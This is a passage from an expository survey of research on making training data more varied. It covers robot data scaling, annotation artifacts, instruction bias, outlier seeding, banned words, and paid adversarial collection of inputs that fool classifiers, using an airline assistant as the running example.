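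The trained model often scored 0% on problems that needed a new method. For example, it had learned to find the roots of cubic equations by testing likely fractions, and was then tested on x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which needs a clever substitution that turns it into a quadratic. Such problems are also harder than the training problems, so *OMEGA* does not separate novelty from difficulty as clearly as the paired ciphers did.

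Before this training, the model already solved 70% of the matrix problems that supposedly needed a new method, so the method was presumably not new to it. Training on a narrow set of a thousand problems that needed a different method cut its accuracy to 40%, because the model learned a habit that displaced a better one.

All these models are small by current standards. Zhao and colleagues found the same failures in models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, which is evidence that a somewhat larger model would have failed too. But the largest models also have much broader pretraining data, which leaves fewer things out, and many have been trained extensively to reason. The performance gap between common and rare ciphers nearly closed between GPT-4 and o1, AI models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and scores on tests designed to be new have risen quickly. The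 controlled experiments show that missing coverage by itself can make a model fail, but they don't measure how often a large model will fail on an unusual case, such as the cello in the airline example.

### Variety and quantity in robot training

Each demonstration of a task takes a person's time, so robot researchers have long had to decide whether to record more demonstrations or to record in more places. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) is an influential comparison of the two. People used a hand-held gripper to show how to pour water from a bottle into a mug and how to put a computer mouse on its mat. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations in up to 32 places, with dozens of different bottles and mice. The researchers trained robot policies, the programs that control a robot's movements, on different subsets of the recordings. They then ran more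 than 15,000 trials on real robots, always in places or with objects that the policy had not seen.

Training on more objects helped a great deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect performance, policies trained on eight objects scored above 0.8 with unfamiliar objects, and those trained on 32 scored above 0.9. Extra demonstrations soon stopped helping. When the researchers paired each place with its own object, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were eight, sixteen or 32 pairs. They therefore recommended recording 50 demonstrations in each place and then moving on. Four people followed this advice and collected data for two new tasks in one afternoon. In unfamiliar places, robots trained on that data folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%.

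Adding variety also has diminishing returns. The gap to a perfect score followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of pairs shrank the gap by the same fraction. With 32 pairs, the model scored about 0.93 on the mouse task, and a curve fitted to just six data points implied that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs.

The robots also relied on a vision component from DINOv2, a model already trained on a very large collection of images. When the researchers trained the same component from scratch on the demonstrations alone, the score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Demonstrations from 32 rooms were varied enough only because the component had already learned from much more varied images. Although the rooms and bottles were new, each policy did only the one task it had been taught.

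Later work with robots mostly supports the finding that variety matters more than quantity. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), researchers tested robots in four countries and found that more data from the same locations soon stopped helping, while data from new locations kept helping. A policy trained on large and varied data even did better in an unfamiliar place than a policy trained specifically for that place. The equivalent for the airline would be an assistant trained on messages to fifty other companies doing better than one trained on the airline's own archive.

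*EgoVerse* (2026), which presents a collection of first-person recordings of people at work, reports several experiments that kept the total recording time fixed, at between two and eight hours, and varied the number of scenes or people. More scenes and more people both helped, but scenes helped more reliably. The experiments measured how far the predicted movements differed from human ones, and the 2024 study had found that this measure often does not match a robot's success in the real world.

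Models also need far more varied training data to handle some changes than others. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), the success rate from an unfamiliar camera angle rose from 27% to 43% when the number of training environments increased from 100 to 10,000. The researchers suggest that handling changes in lighting and distracting objects may require less variety.

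*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, November 2026) gives evidence, which the work above does not, that practice on some tasks helps with tasks a robot has never practised. The researchers started with a general-purpose policy that could already do many tasks, but unreliably. They had it attempt a set of training tasks several times, updated it using the pooled attempts, and repeated the cycle. As they increased the number and variety of training tasks, the policy also improved on tasks they had left out, including tasks in other scenes and with other types of object.

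How the system learned from its attempts made a large difference. The simplest method fine-tuned the policy to imitate its own successful attempts. The other methods trained a critic, a second network that estimates how well an action is likely to turn out in a given task. Either the robot generated several candidate actions and carried out the one the critic rated highest, or the researchers trained the policy to produce actions the critic rated highly. Both uses of the critic improved performance on unseen tasks substantially more than imitation did, and training the policy on the ratings worked best. The critic may have helped more because it also learns from failed attempts, which imitation discards.

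Besides being numerous, the training tasks had to call for many different solution strategies and be related to the test tasks, since Korniak and colleagues regard generalisation to arbitrary tasks as unrealistic. *OMEGA* also used reinforcement learning, but each experiment trained on a narrow set of problems, and the models seldom improved on anything except harder versions of those problems. Mathematics and robotics differ too much for a direct comparison, but together the two studies suggest that the breadth of the training tasks strongly affects whether new skills carry over to other tasks.

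If the same is true of text, the airline would do better to collect a few messages about each of many awkward objects than 120 messages about cellos. It would choose the objects so that some need a second seat, some have to go in the hold, some need a permit and some must be politely refused.

### Counting how often a fact appears

For the largest models, researchers have to rely on correlations between how often something appears in public text and how well a model knows it. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about rarely documented facts. They looked for disagreements about the same fact among web pages that a standard quality filter would discard. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. The models had to answer from memory and received full credit only if they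 gave both accounts.

The best model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions, failed completely on 2.4%, and gave only one account on the rest. Pan and colleagues also counted the pages that supported each account. The share of answers with both accounts was about 15 percentage points higher when the less common account had more pages by one standard deviation, a typical difference between questions. More pages for the common account went with about 10 points fewer complete failures, but also with about 14 points more one-sided answers. Frequency therefore seems to matter separately for each version of a fact, even when the subject as a whole is well known.

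These scores are not error rates, because most people would accept August 26 as a full answer, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some accounts may reflect a source's mistake. A model may leave out a doubtful date because the date was rare in its training data, or because it appeared beside the usual one often enough for the model to treat it as wrong.

Page counts are also only a proxy for what a model was trained on. Developers discard some pages and repeat others, and many sample Wikipedia repeatedly. That may partly explain why the models gave both accounts for 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events but only 6.2% of those about consumer products. Even exact counts would not prove that frequency was the cause, since a fact that appears on many pages is probably also more famous and easier to state.

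Besides exposure, a model's size and settings affect whether it gives the right answer. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers with both accounts rose from 1.7% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 32.3% for the one with 397 billion, so a fact too rare for a small model to retain may be common enough for a large one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14 points when the researchers switched on its reasoning, which changed nothing about its training, so it must have already stored some facts that it could not retrieve without reasoning. Badhe and colleagues describe how a model can also lose a fact when its next word is chosen, because the usual procedures rule out the least likely candidates, which may include a correct but rare name. In such cases, changing a setting may solve the problem at less cost than collecting more examples.

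Where a model does lack knowledge, the number of new examples it needs depends on what it already favours. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Prior Barriers*, work this out for an idealised learner that starts fine-tuning with more support for some concepts than for others. If a rival concept starts out with more support than the right one, the number of examples that guarantees success rises by

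extra examples = 8B/ε

Here B is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the rival's initial support to the right concept's, and ε measures how well an average example distinguishes the two.

Suppose the airline's archive gives the assistant 1,000 times more support for the old baggage limit than for the new one. B is then about 6.9, and if ε is 0.5, the guarantee requires about 110 extra examples. If the old limit had a million times more support, it would require only about 220. The type of example matters more, because ε falls towards zero when the examples would look the same under either rule. A thousand new messages about lost suitcases would teach the assistant almost nothing about the new limit, but each message about a bag that one rule allows and the other forbids would help a lot.

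## Experiments on instructions, seed examples and wording limits

Suppose an airline needs messages about many awkward objects. It asks 200 crowdworkers to write five varied messages each about bringing something unusual on board, and shows them the cello question as a seed example. Many of the messages will probably be about guitars. People stay close to the example they are shown, reuse any quick way of producing the next item, and write the first thing that comes to mind, which is often what others thought of first too. One contributor's five messages may therefore differ widely from one another but still match the next contributor's five.

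Researchers first measured the damage this does to datasets, then tested changes to the instructions, the seeds and the permitted wording. Most of that work dates from 2017 to 2023 and used models far weaker than today's, but people's writing habits have probably changed less. But contributors can now paste in a chatbot's answer. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), a crowdsourcing study of short stories and scientific hypotheses, found that answers became much more alike when people simply copied AI-generated ones.

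### Annotation artifacts

The best-known early evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the SNLI dataset, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A model was then given the caption and one of the sentences, and had to decide which of the three types the sentence was.

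Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the written sentences without the captions, which should have made the task impossible. The classifier was right 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35% for guessing the most common label.

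The classifier succeeded because the writers had taken shortcuts. They wrote true sentences by changing "dog" to "animal" or dropping a number, and sentences that might be true by adding a reason or a purpose. For false sentences, they used "nobody" or "no", or described someone sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. So many of the captions described dogs that the word "cat" became a sign of a false sentence. The sentences that might be true also tended to be the longest, so length was another clue.

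Some of these shortcuts may have come from the instructions. The sample caption described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned animals outdoors and puppies running to catch a stick. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of true sentences, and purposes, like catching a stick, were typical of sentences that might be true. Nobody collected the data again with different examples, so the writers might have used the same shortcuts without them.

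Scores on these datasets overstated how good the models were. The best of three strong models got 86.5% of the SNLI test right, but only 72.7% of the items that the classifier that never saw the captions had got wrong. Removing the easy items afterwards does not necessarily solve the problem. If a developer deletes every false sentence that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two groups and becomes a clue to those.

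Individual writers have habits too. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied three datasets, including OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Only 84 people wrote its 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%. BERT, a standard language model at the time, could recognise that person's questions with a score of 0.8 out of 1. Adding the writer's identity to each question raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, although who wrote a question is irrelevant to its scientific answer.

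The researchers then tested BERT on OpenBookQA questions from five small groups of writers whose work was not in its training data. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Those writers might just have written harder questions, so the researchers took the most prolific writers and moved a few of each person's questions into the training data, keeping its total size the same. If the questions were only harder, a few examples should have made little difference, but accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in a second dataset. It hardly changed in MultiNLI, where 380 people had written some 400,000 examples and no one had written a large share. Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the test and the training data.

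### Instruction bias

Copying from the instructions is easier to show across many datasets. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 benchmarks, most of which test question answering. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions followed one wording pattern, such as "How long did…", and about 61% of the items that contributors wrote followed it too. In some cases, the pattern was more common in the contributors' items than in the examples. For one benchmark, about 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with 59% of the collected questions.

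These figures alone do not prove copying, because "how long" is the natural way to ask about a duration. So the researchers asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. Adding examples raised the share of "how long" questions from 38% to 68%, and the share of questions that asked for a name from 8% to 32%. The test was small, and these students are not typical crowdworkers, but it isolates the effect of the examples. More than half of the "how long" questions would probably have appeared without them.

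A model's score can depend heavily on these patterns. The example questions for DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, mostly asked things like how many field goals a player had kicked. A model trained only on questions of that form scored 75.7 out of 100 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. When the training data also included other kinds of questions, the model scored 78.9 on those. This improvement was possible only because more than a third of contributors' questions did not follow the pattern.

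Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each contributor a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples. Adding more examples alone may not be enough, since the benchmarks whose contributors exaggerated the pattern had relatively many. Instructions also affect which topics people explore. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that when testers try to provoke harmful output, the type of risk named in their instructions affects the results about as much as the choice of model.

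### Different examples and prompts

Developers of assistants often ask contributors to paraphrase a sentence, because the right answer to the original is also the right answer to every correct paraphrase, so nobody has to write a new answer. In *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017) tested 13 versions of this task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and collected 200 paraphrases with each version. They checked by hand whether each paraphrase kept the original's meaning, and measured diversity by how many of its short word sequences were absent from the original.

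Contributors imitated how much the examples changed the original sentence. When the sample paraphrases altered both the words and the sentence structure, diversity was 68 out of 100 and 74% of the paraphrases were correct. When the samples only swapped words, diversity fell to 55 but 90% were correct. With no examples, the figures were 63 and 84%. The graduate students had produced more varied questions without examples, but here the examples that changed both words and structure led to more diversity than having none. The students were inventing questions, while these contributors had a sentence to paraphrase, and an example with larger changes may have shown them how far they could depart from it. *WeAudit* (2025) notes that earlier research also found that the effect of examples varies with the task and how they are presented.

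Changing the seed produced the most varied paraphrases. In one version, new contributors received an earlier contributor's paraphrase instead of the original, and the researchers always passed on the one that differed most from the original. Diversity rose to 74, while the share of correct paraphrases fell to 68%. With only 200 paraphrases per version, that fall could be due to chance, but small changes in meaning would be expected to accumulate as sentences pass from person to person. Some changes are easy to miss. For example, one contributor changed a question about whether Professor Stout was the only person who taught a course into one about whether anyone else taught it, which reverses the answer. A bonus for novel paraphrases made almost no difference to diversity. Jiang and colleagues did not train any models on the results.

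### Outlier seeding

Outlier seeding also passes unusual sentences on to new contributors, but adds checks to stop the meaning from drifting. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues developed it at Clinc, a company that builds conversational assistants, and described it in *Outlier Detection for Improved Data Quality and Diversity in Dialog Systems* (2019). A program turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It averages the vectors of all the sentences that make the same request, then ranks the sentences by their distance from that average and treats the farthest as outliers.

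Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show one round. Suppose that the airline's seed is "Can I take my cello into the cabin?" and that contributors write these five sentences:

| Sentence | Vector | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Can I bring my cello into the cabin? | (3, 3) | 1.4 |
| May I take my cello on board? | (3, 2) | 2.2 |
| Is my cello allowed in the cabin? | (2, 3) | 2.2 |
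| Could my cello have the seat next to mine? | (8, 2) | 4.5 |
| How much is a good cello? | (4, 10) | 6.0 |

The first numbers and the second numbers each add up to 20, so the average is (4, 4). The distance for the fourth sentence is √((8 − 4)² + (2 − 4)²), or about 4.5. If the airline keeps the two sentences farthest from the average, it keeps the ones about the next seat and the price of a cello. It can't tell from distance alone which is a useful rarity and which is a mistake, so another contributor reads both and rejects the price question.

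In a second check, a contributor compares the remaining sentence with the most similar sentence from a different type of request, perhaps "Could my son have the seat next to mine?", and decides whether it still belongs with the cello questions. If it does, it becomes the seed for the next round, where people might write "Do I need a second ticket for my cello?" That is a slightly different question, which shows how the method can reach new material and why it needs the checks.

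Larson and colleagues ran three rounds of this on ten types of banking request, treating the farthest 10% as outliers. For comparison, they ran one collection that kept the original seeds throughout and another that picked new seeds at random from the previous round. On a scale where 0 means identical sentences and 1 means no shared words, diversity was 0.911 with the original seeds, 0.916 with random ones and 0.944 with outliers, so most of the gain came from choosing unusual seeds rather than just new ones. By the third round, contributors rewording questions about a bank's routing number had begun to call it the "ABA", another name for the code.

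The effect on trained models was much larger than those diversity scores suggest. A simple classifier trained on the original-seed sentences correctly identified 99% of requests on a test of the same kind, but only 81% on a test of outlier-seeded sentences. Training on outlier-seeded data raised accuracy on the outlier-seeded test to 98% and left it at 99% on the original-seed test. When the task was to pick out details such as dates and currencies, the score on the outlier-seeded test rose less, from 93.1 to 94.9.

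The researchers do not give an error rate for the three collections, so it is unclear whether the extra variety led to more mistakes. They tested the ranking separately on about 2,000 paraphrases, 51 of which were errors. A checker who read only the top fifth of the ranking could find over 85% of these errors.

### Banned words

Another remedy is to ban the obvious wording. The idea goes back to a 2004 game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish, in which pairs of players labelled pictures and could not use labels that earlier players had agreed on. Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020) adapted it to whole sentences in *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*. They trained a simple classifier on the sentences collected so far, found the words it relied on most to recognise each type of request, and banned those words in the next round. The form rejected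 any sentence containing a banned word. In one illustration, contributors who had to reword "What is the capital of Florida?" without "capital" asked where to find the seat of government, and those who could not use "Florida" asked about the sunshine state.

The researchers first used banned words to make existing tests harder. BERT identified the right request in 88.2% of paraphrases from ATIS, a dataset of flight-booking requests, when no words were banned, and in 55.0% when two were. That was the largest drop among five datasets, and the median drop was 9 points. Vocabulary usually grew as well. For one dataset, contributors used 946 different words with no words banned and 1,345 with six banned.

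Some of the new wording was useful, such as a question about how much somebody owed "uncle sam" in tax. But a contributor who was not allowed to write "tires" or "change" asked when the car needed new shoes, which Larson and colleagues admit few people would say. The sentences sometimes became stranger as more words were banned, so the researchers suggest that two banned words may be enough. They checked by hand that the paraphrases kept their meaning but do not say how many failed.

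They also compared banned words with outlier seeding, using the same banking requests. The figures are the percentages of requests that BERT identified correctly:

| Training data | Original-seed test | Outlier-seeded test | Banned-word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seeds | 99.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Outlier seeds | 98.7 | 98.4 | 80.9 |
| Banned words | 99.0 | 89.7 | 97.6 |
| A mix of all three, with no more data in total | 99.0 | 98.8 | 97.6 |

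The model trained on outlier-seeded paraphrases did slightly worse on the banned-word test than one trained on ordinary paraphrases. Training on banned-word paraphrases helped somewhat on the outlier-seeded test. The mix did about as well as the best single method on every test, so an airline with a fixed budget would do better to divide it among several methods. *ChatGPT to Replace Crowdsourcing of Paraphrases for Intent Classification* (2023) cites a second study, in which Ramírez and colleagues also found that banning words led to more varied paraphrases and more robust models.

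### Planned and monitored collection

Outlier seeding and banned words respond to what contributors have already written. A developer can also decide beforehand what the data should contain and compare this with what arrives. Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues (2023) built a dashboard for this in *Designing Data*. The team records the expected share of each group and condition, and the dashboard plots the actual shares over the expected ones as the data come in.

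The team tried the approach on data from phone motion sensors, training a model to tell which hand a person was typing with. The planning questions prompted them to record phone size, hand length and nail length, which such studies seldom record. When the first recordings arrived, the dashboard showed that no participant was over 38 and none was Black or Indigenous. Two more waves of recruitment, which brought the total to 33 people, widened the age range but only partly corrected the racial imbalance. The share of left-handed people had matched the plan from the start, but the team later questioned the plan, because a sample with as small a share of left-handers as the population may not give a model enough examples to learn how they type.

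To test whether such gaps matter, the researchers trained models on equal amounts of data, leaving out one group at a time. A model trained without recordings of people lying on their right side and typing with their left hand did worse than chance on such recordings. Leaving out an activity or an age group usually hurt performance more than leaving out a hand size, gender or race. These comparisons don't measure how much the dashboard helped, because nobody ran the same collection without it.

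Hopkins and colleagues did not report an error rate either, but to look for faulty recordings, they ranked the data by how unfamiliar it was to a trained model. The most unfamiliar recordings included both distorted signals and good data from underrepresented people, such as an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone. Automatic deletion removed both kinds, so a person had to review them, just as someone has to separate a rare cello question from a mistaken one.

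The same approach can work for text. *More Diverse Dialogue Datasets via Diversity-Informed Data Collection* (2020) describes a system that kept running statistics on a set of conversations and used them to choose which participants to collect more from. This produced significantly more diverse data than ordinary collection, and models trained on it were better at recognising emotions and generating dialogue.

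In *STAR* (2024), a method for testing models for harmful output, a program fills in an instruction template with a different combination of features for each attempt, so that contributors cover the area evenly. The airline could combine an object, a route and a problem, and ask one person to write as somebody who has a falcon, a connection on another carrier and a missing permit. An instruction can include only as many features as a contributor can keep in mind.

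A plan covers only what people thought to include. For example, every participant in the phone study worked for the same large technology company. Before building the dashboard, the researchers interviewed 24 people with experience of machine learning and data collection, and nearly all of them said it was hard to know which people and features a dataset lacked.

### Variety and real use

More varied wording does not always make training data more useful. In *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) tried similar methods with five language models as the writers, across six datasets. Banning words increased the number of different words in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, but the increase was not statistically significant, and classifiers trained on the results did not improve significantly. Showing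 the models earlier outliers as hints increased the number of different words in only 9 of the 30 combinations, but it was the only method that often improved the classifiers. Language models may respond to such instructions differently from people.

The experiments with human paraphrases have a related weakness, because they tested models on sentences from the same kinds of collection. A score of 98% on outlier-seeded sentences shows that a classifier can classify sentences from people who have been pushed towards unusual wording, but not that customers write that way. Distance from the average can't separate rare sentences from ones nobody would say, since both can be far from it. Parmar and colleagues wanted to compare crowdsourced questions with ones that people ask naturally, but knew of no suitable collection of complex natural questions.

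The airline could compare its training data with its own chat log, using a coverage score from Larson and colleagues. The score is the average similarity between each test sentence and the training sentence most like it. Outlier seeding raised this score from 0.45 to 0.56 on the unusual banking sentences but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.64 on the ordinary ones. Accuracy on the ordinary sentences did not fall. The airline might gain little from the extra variety if its customers write mostly ordinary sentences, which a sample of real messages would help it check.

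Paraphrasing also cannot add new kinds of request, because a correct paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original. It can help when a model fails on unfamiliar wording, as BERT clearly did. But the airline could collect fifty ways to ask about a cello and still have no message about a falcon. To get one, it would have to ask contributors for different situations or recruit someone who travels with birds.

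## Experiments on live feedback, payment and training of contributors

The airline could get messages about falcons as well as cellos by paying a bonus for any message the assistant answers wrongly, instead of asking people to reword sentences. Contributors would then look for the assistant's weak points, but mostly where the bonus is easiest to earn. Suppose the bonus is 50 cents, and finding a wrong answer takes ten minutes with questions about animals but two minutes with six-leg rebookings. Contributors would earn $3 an hour from animal questions and $15 from rebookings, so the airline would mostly receive rebookings, which its archive already contains.

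Contributors tend to submit whatever takes the least effort and still meets the payment rule. Researchers have tried to make that the same as the data they want by giving faster feedback, changing the rule, offering hints or suggested questions, and training contributors.

### Beat the Machine

Attenberg and colleagues encountered this problem in 2011 with Beat the Machine, their system for paying people to find unknown unknowns. Contributors on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked for web pages that a classifier would misclassify. The researchers went through four versions of the interface.

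In the first version, contributors submitted the URLs of pages that they expected to fool the classifier. They earned one cent for every five URLs and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier had got wrong, so one success could pay as much as 250 ordinary submissions. Trusted judges had to read each page to decide whether it counted, which took from a few minutes to a few hours, and until then contributors could not tell whether their approach was working.

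The second version immediately showed contributors the classifier's label for a page, so they could decide whether to submit it. They received provisional points that turned into cash once a judge confirmed the error. Contributors could therefore search by trial and error, and they soon found that harmless pages wrongly flagged as hateful were much easier to find than hateful pages the classifier had missed. Both kinds earned the bonus, but the researchers mainly wanted the missed pages. Some contributors also cheated by submitting random pages and claiming every time that the classifier was wrong.

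Attenberg and colleagues therefore split the work into two tasks, one for hateful pages that the classifier had passed as harmless and one for harmless pages that it had flagged. Contributors found this easier to understand, and it let the system reject many useless submissions without a judge. If someone on the first task submitted a page that the classifier clearly labelled as hateful, the system could reject it because the classifier had not missed it.

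The last change, in the fourth version, was to the payment. A fixed bonus pays as much for a borderline page as for one that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. The new bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents for confidence close to 100%. Contributors also earned a little for pages that the classifier labelled correctly but with only about 60% confidence.

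The researchers compared this final version with a common form of quality control, in which people inspect equal numbers of pages from each band of classifier confidence. On hate speech, 27% of the pages that contributors submitted were classifier errors, compared with 9% of the inspected pages. For a second classifier, for adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors that contributors found were pages that the classifier had classified as harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors found by inspection were near misses.

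The yields somewhat overstate the contributors' success. Contributors saw the classifier's output before submitting a page, so the pages they tried and dropped are not counted, whereas every inspected page is. Attenberg and colleagues give no figures for the time or money spent per error. They also report yields only for the last version, so the effect of each change is unknown. The difference in the kind of error found is more convincing, because inspectors could have raised their yield only by checking more borderline pages, which would have led them to even fewer confident errors.

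The errors that contributors found also resembled one another. New classifiers trained on some of these pages did well on the rest, but poorly on the errors found by inspection. The researchers concluded that contributors had found whole areas that the original classifier missed, rather than isolated errors. Part of the similarity may come from how contributors searched, since anyone who finds a type of page that pays 50 cents has a reason to look for more of it. The airline would learn a lot about the first gap that people found, but little about how many others there were.

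### Adversarial questions about pictures

Beat the Machine relied on text from the web. Han, Dong and Demartini argue in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* that asking people to make pictures that fool a model is unrealistic, and that even searching the web for them is slow. They instead searched an existing collection, using people's descriptions of the images to find ones that a classifier had probably misjudged. One classifier, trained only on zebras, birds and trains, labelled an aeroplane as a bird with a confidence of 0.999.

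Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) avoided the difficulty in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* by supplying the picture and asking contributors only for a question about it. Contributors to VQA, the standard dataset for this task, had been told to ask something that a smart robot probably could not answer, but they had no model to test their questions on. For the new dataset, AdVQA, contributors typed a question, immediately saw the answer of the model that had won a 2020 competition, and reported whether it was wrong.

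Several features of the interface limited wasted effort. The task ended as soon as the model gave a wrong answer or the contributor had tried ten questions, so nobody had to keep writing questions about a picture the model handled well. Contributors could also skip a picture after three failed attempts, because some pictures suggest few questions. A magnifier let them zoom in and ask about small details, and the people who checked the questions had one too.

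Other features discouraged bad questions. Before starting, contributors studied examples and passed a quiz on judging whether an answer was correct and whether a question was valid. A question was valid if the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer it. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because it needs no picture. Contributors earned the bonus only if two other people confirmed that the question was valid and the model's answer was wrong.

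Contributors claimed that 43.7% of their 75,669 questions had fooled the model. Checkers confirmed this for 37.7% of all the questions, so about one claim in seven failed. Without the checks, contributors would have been paid for about 4,500 questions that were invalid or that the model had answered correctly. A confirmed success took just under four minutes on average.

The search changed what people asked about. Questions with a number as their answer rose from 12% in the test portion of the ordinary dataset to 42% in AdVQA, while yes-or-no questions fell from 38% to 18%. Many other questions required reading text in the picture. Researchers already knew that such models were bad at counting and reading, and contributors evidently found this out too. "How many?" is also quick to type and suits almost any picture. The magnifier may have led people to ask about small lettering, but Sheng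 and colleagues did not test the features separately.

AdVQA is only partly a collection of out-of-distribution inputs, because it includes counting questions, which are hard for these models but not rare. But about half of its answers never appear in VQA's training data. Contributors who are paid for finding model errors supply both hard but familiar questions and out-of-distribution ones, in whatever mix is easiest to produce.

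Contributors also adapted to the particular model they were trying to fool. That model answered only 10% of the AdVQA test questions correctly, compared with 74% on the ordinary dataset. A second copy of the same design, trained from a different random starting point, scored 27% on AdVQA. Some of the questions therefore seem to have exploited quirks of one copy, though the second copy's score may be higher partly because the researchers had also used AdVQA questions to choose its best version. All the other models did badly too, while people answered 91% correctly, so most of the questions exposed weaknesses that the models shared.

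### Hints about the model's rules

Trial and error is slow when contributors know nothing about how a model works. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) gave them an approximate rule for a classifier's predictions and asked for a counterexample. A program summarised the classifier's confident predictions in short rules, such as "a film review that contains 'best' and does not contain 'bad' is positive". It then showed each contributor a rule and a review that fitted it and that the classifier had confidently labelled as positive.

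If the review was actually negative, the contributor reported it as an unknown unknown. If it was positive, they rewrote it as a negative review that still fitted the rule, and the form showed as they typed whether it did. For example, "The best part of this film was the walk home" would qualify because it contains "best", avoids "bad" and is a complaint. If they could not think of a suitable change, they rejected the original review.

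At the airline, a rule might be that a message containing "seat" but not "refund" is a request to change seats. A contributor could contradict it with "My cello was in the seat next to mine and now it has a hole in it", which is a claim for damage. Looking for exceptions to the rule leads people to think of situations in which a message contains the expected word but means something else, without telling them what those situations are.

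Vandenhof and Law compared the rule-guided method with an algorithm from *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) that chooses which existing examples people should check. The algorithm groups the examples by similarity and the model's confidence, samples from each group, and then concentrates on the groups where errors turn up. Each method earned one point for every confirmed unknown unknown, minus a fixed penalty for every action a person took. The rule-guided method scored 67.5% higher on film reviews, 32.1% higher on food reviews and 68.5% higher on text messages that might be spam. Its contributors confirmed errors among the existing examples and, unlike the algorithm, also wrote many new examples that the model got wrong.

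The rules helped contributors a great deal with food reviews and text messages, but contributors did about as well without them on film reviews. The film rules also described the classifier poorly, with a precision of only 60.7%, and an inaccurate rule directs contributors to inputs where the model may have no weakness.

The experiment suited the method in two ways. It used a simple classifier that weighed individual words, so short rules about words could describe it fairly well. The researchers had also removed a cluster of similar examples from its training data to make sure there were enough unknown unknowns to find. Such rules could not describe a modern language model as well, though a rule of thumb such as "it treats every animal as a pet" might still help people search for its unknown unknowns.

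*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a method in which crowdworkers or a language model find errors that a model makes with high confidence. A program then generates synthetic examples of the same and related kinds of error.

### Suggested questions

Contributors can receive a draft question instead of a hint. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked people to write questions about Wikipedia passages and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned people to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 checked examples with each. In most versions, a button produced a suggested question, which contributors could accept, edit or ignore. In the adversarial versions, a strong question-answering model replied to each question, and contributors earned a bonus if the model answered incorrectly.

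The versions differed in how a program chose which questions to suggest. It could offer the questions that the writing assistant rated most likely, the ones that the question-answering model got wrong, or the ones about which that model was least certain. Some versions also suggested an answer.

| Version | Median seconds per question | Valid questions that fooled the model | Minutes of work per success |
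|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no suggestions | 57.2 | 0.63% | 192 |
| Standard, likely questions | 37.5 | 0.62% | 145 |
| Standard, questions the model got wrong | 55.6 | 4.02% | 29 |
| Adversarial, no suggestions | 61.5 | 1.86% | 81 |
| Adversarial, questions the model got wrong | 63.9 | 6.30% | 21 |
| Adversarial, the same with suggested answers | 44.2 | 9.46% | 11 |

Likely suggestions cut the time for standard collection by 34.4% but did not make the questions harder for the model. Contributors, who were paid the same for easy and hard sets of questions, just finished sooner. When they were given suggestions that the model had got wrong, they fooled it more than twice as often as people who had a bonus and a live model but no suggestions. A well-chosen starting point helped more than the bonus, much as unusual seeds had helped with paraphrases.

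People were slower than without help in six of the nine adversarial versions that suggested a question but no answer, and the slowest version took 72.1 seconds per question. Drafts that confuse a model often confuse people too, and someone has to fix them. Suggesting an answer as well reduced the time in all six versions that did so. The fastest took 38.5 seconds per question, 37.4% less than adversarial collection without help.

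The highest success rate, 9.5%, is about five times the rate without suggestions. Part of this increase came from the program, which had already selected drafts that fooled the model. In the most successful versions, contributors largely picked out the sound drafts and corrected the others, which Bartolo and colleagues compare to checking. The resulting questions also contain more machine-written material, so they may be less varied than questions that people write from scratch. But contributors requested fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so they must have written some of the questions unaided.

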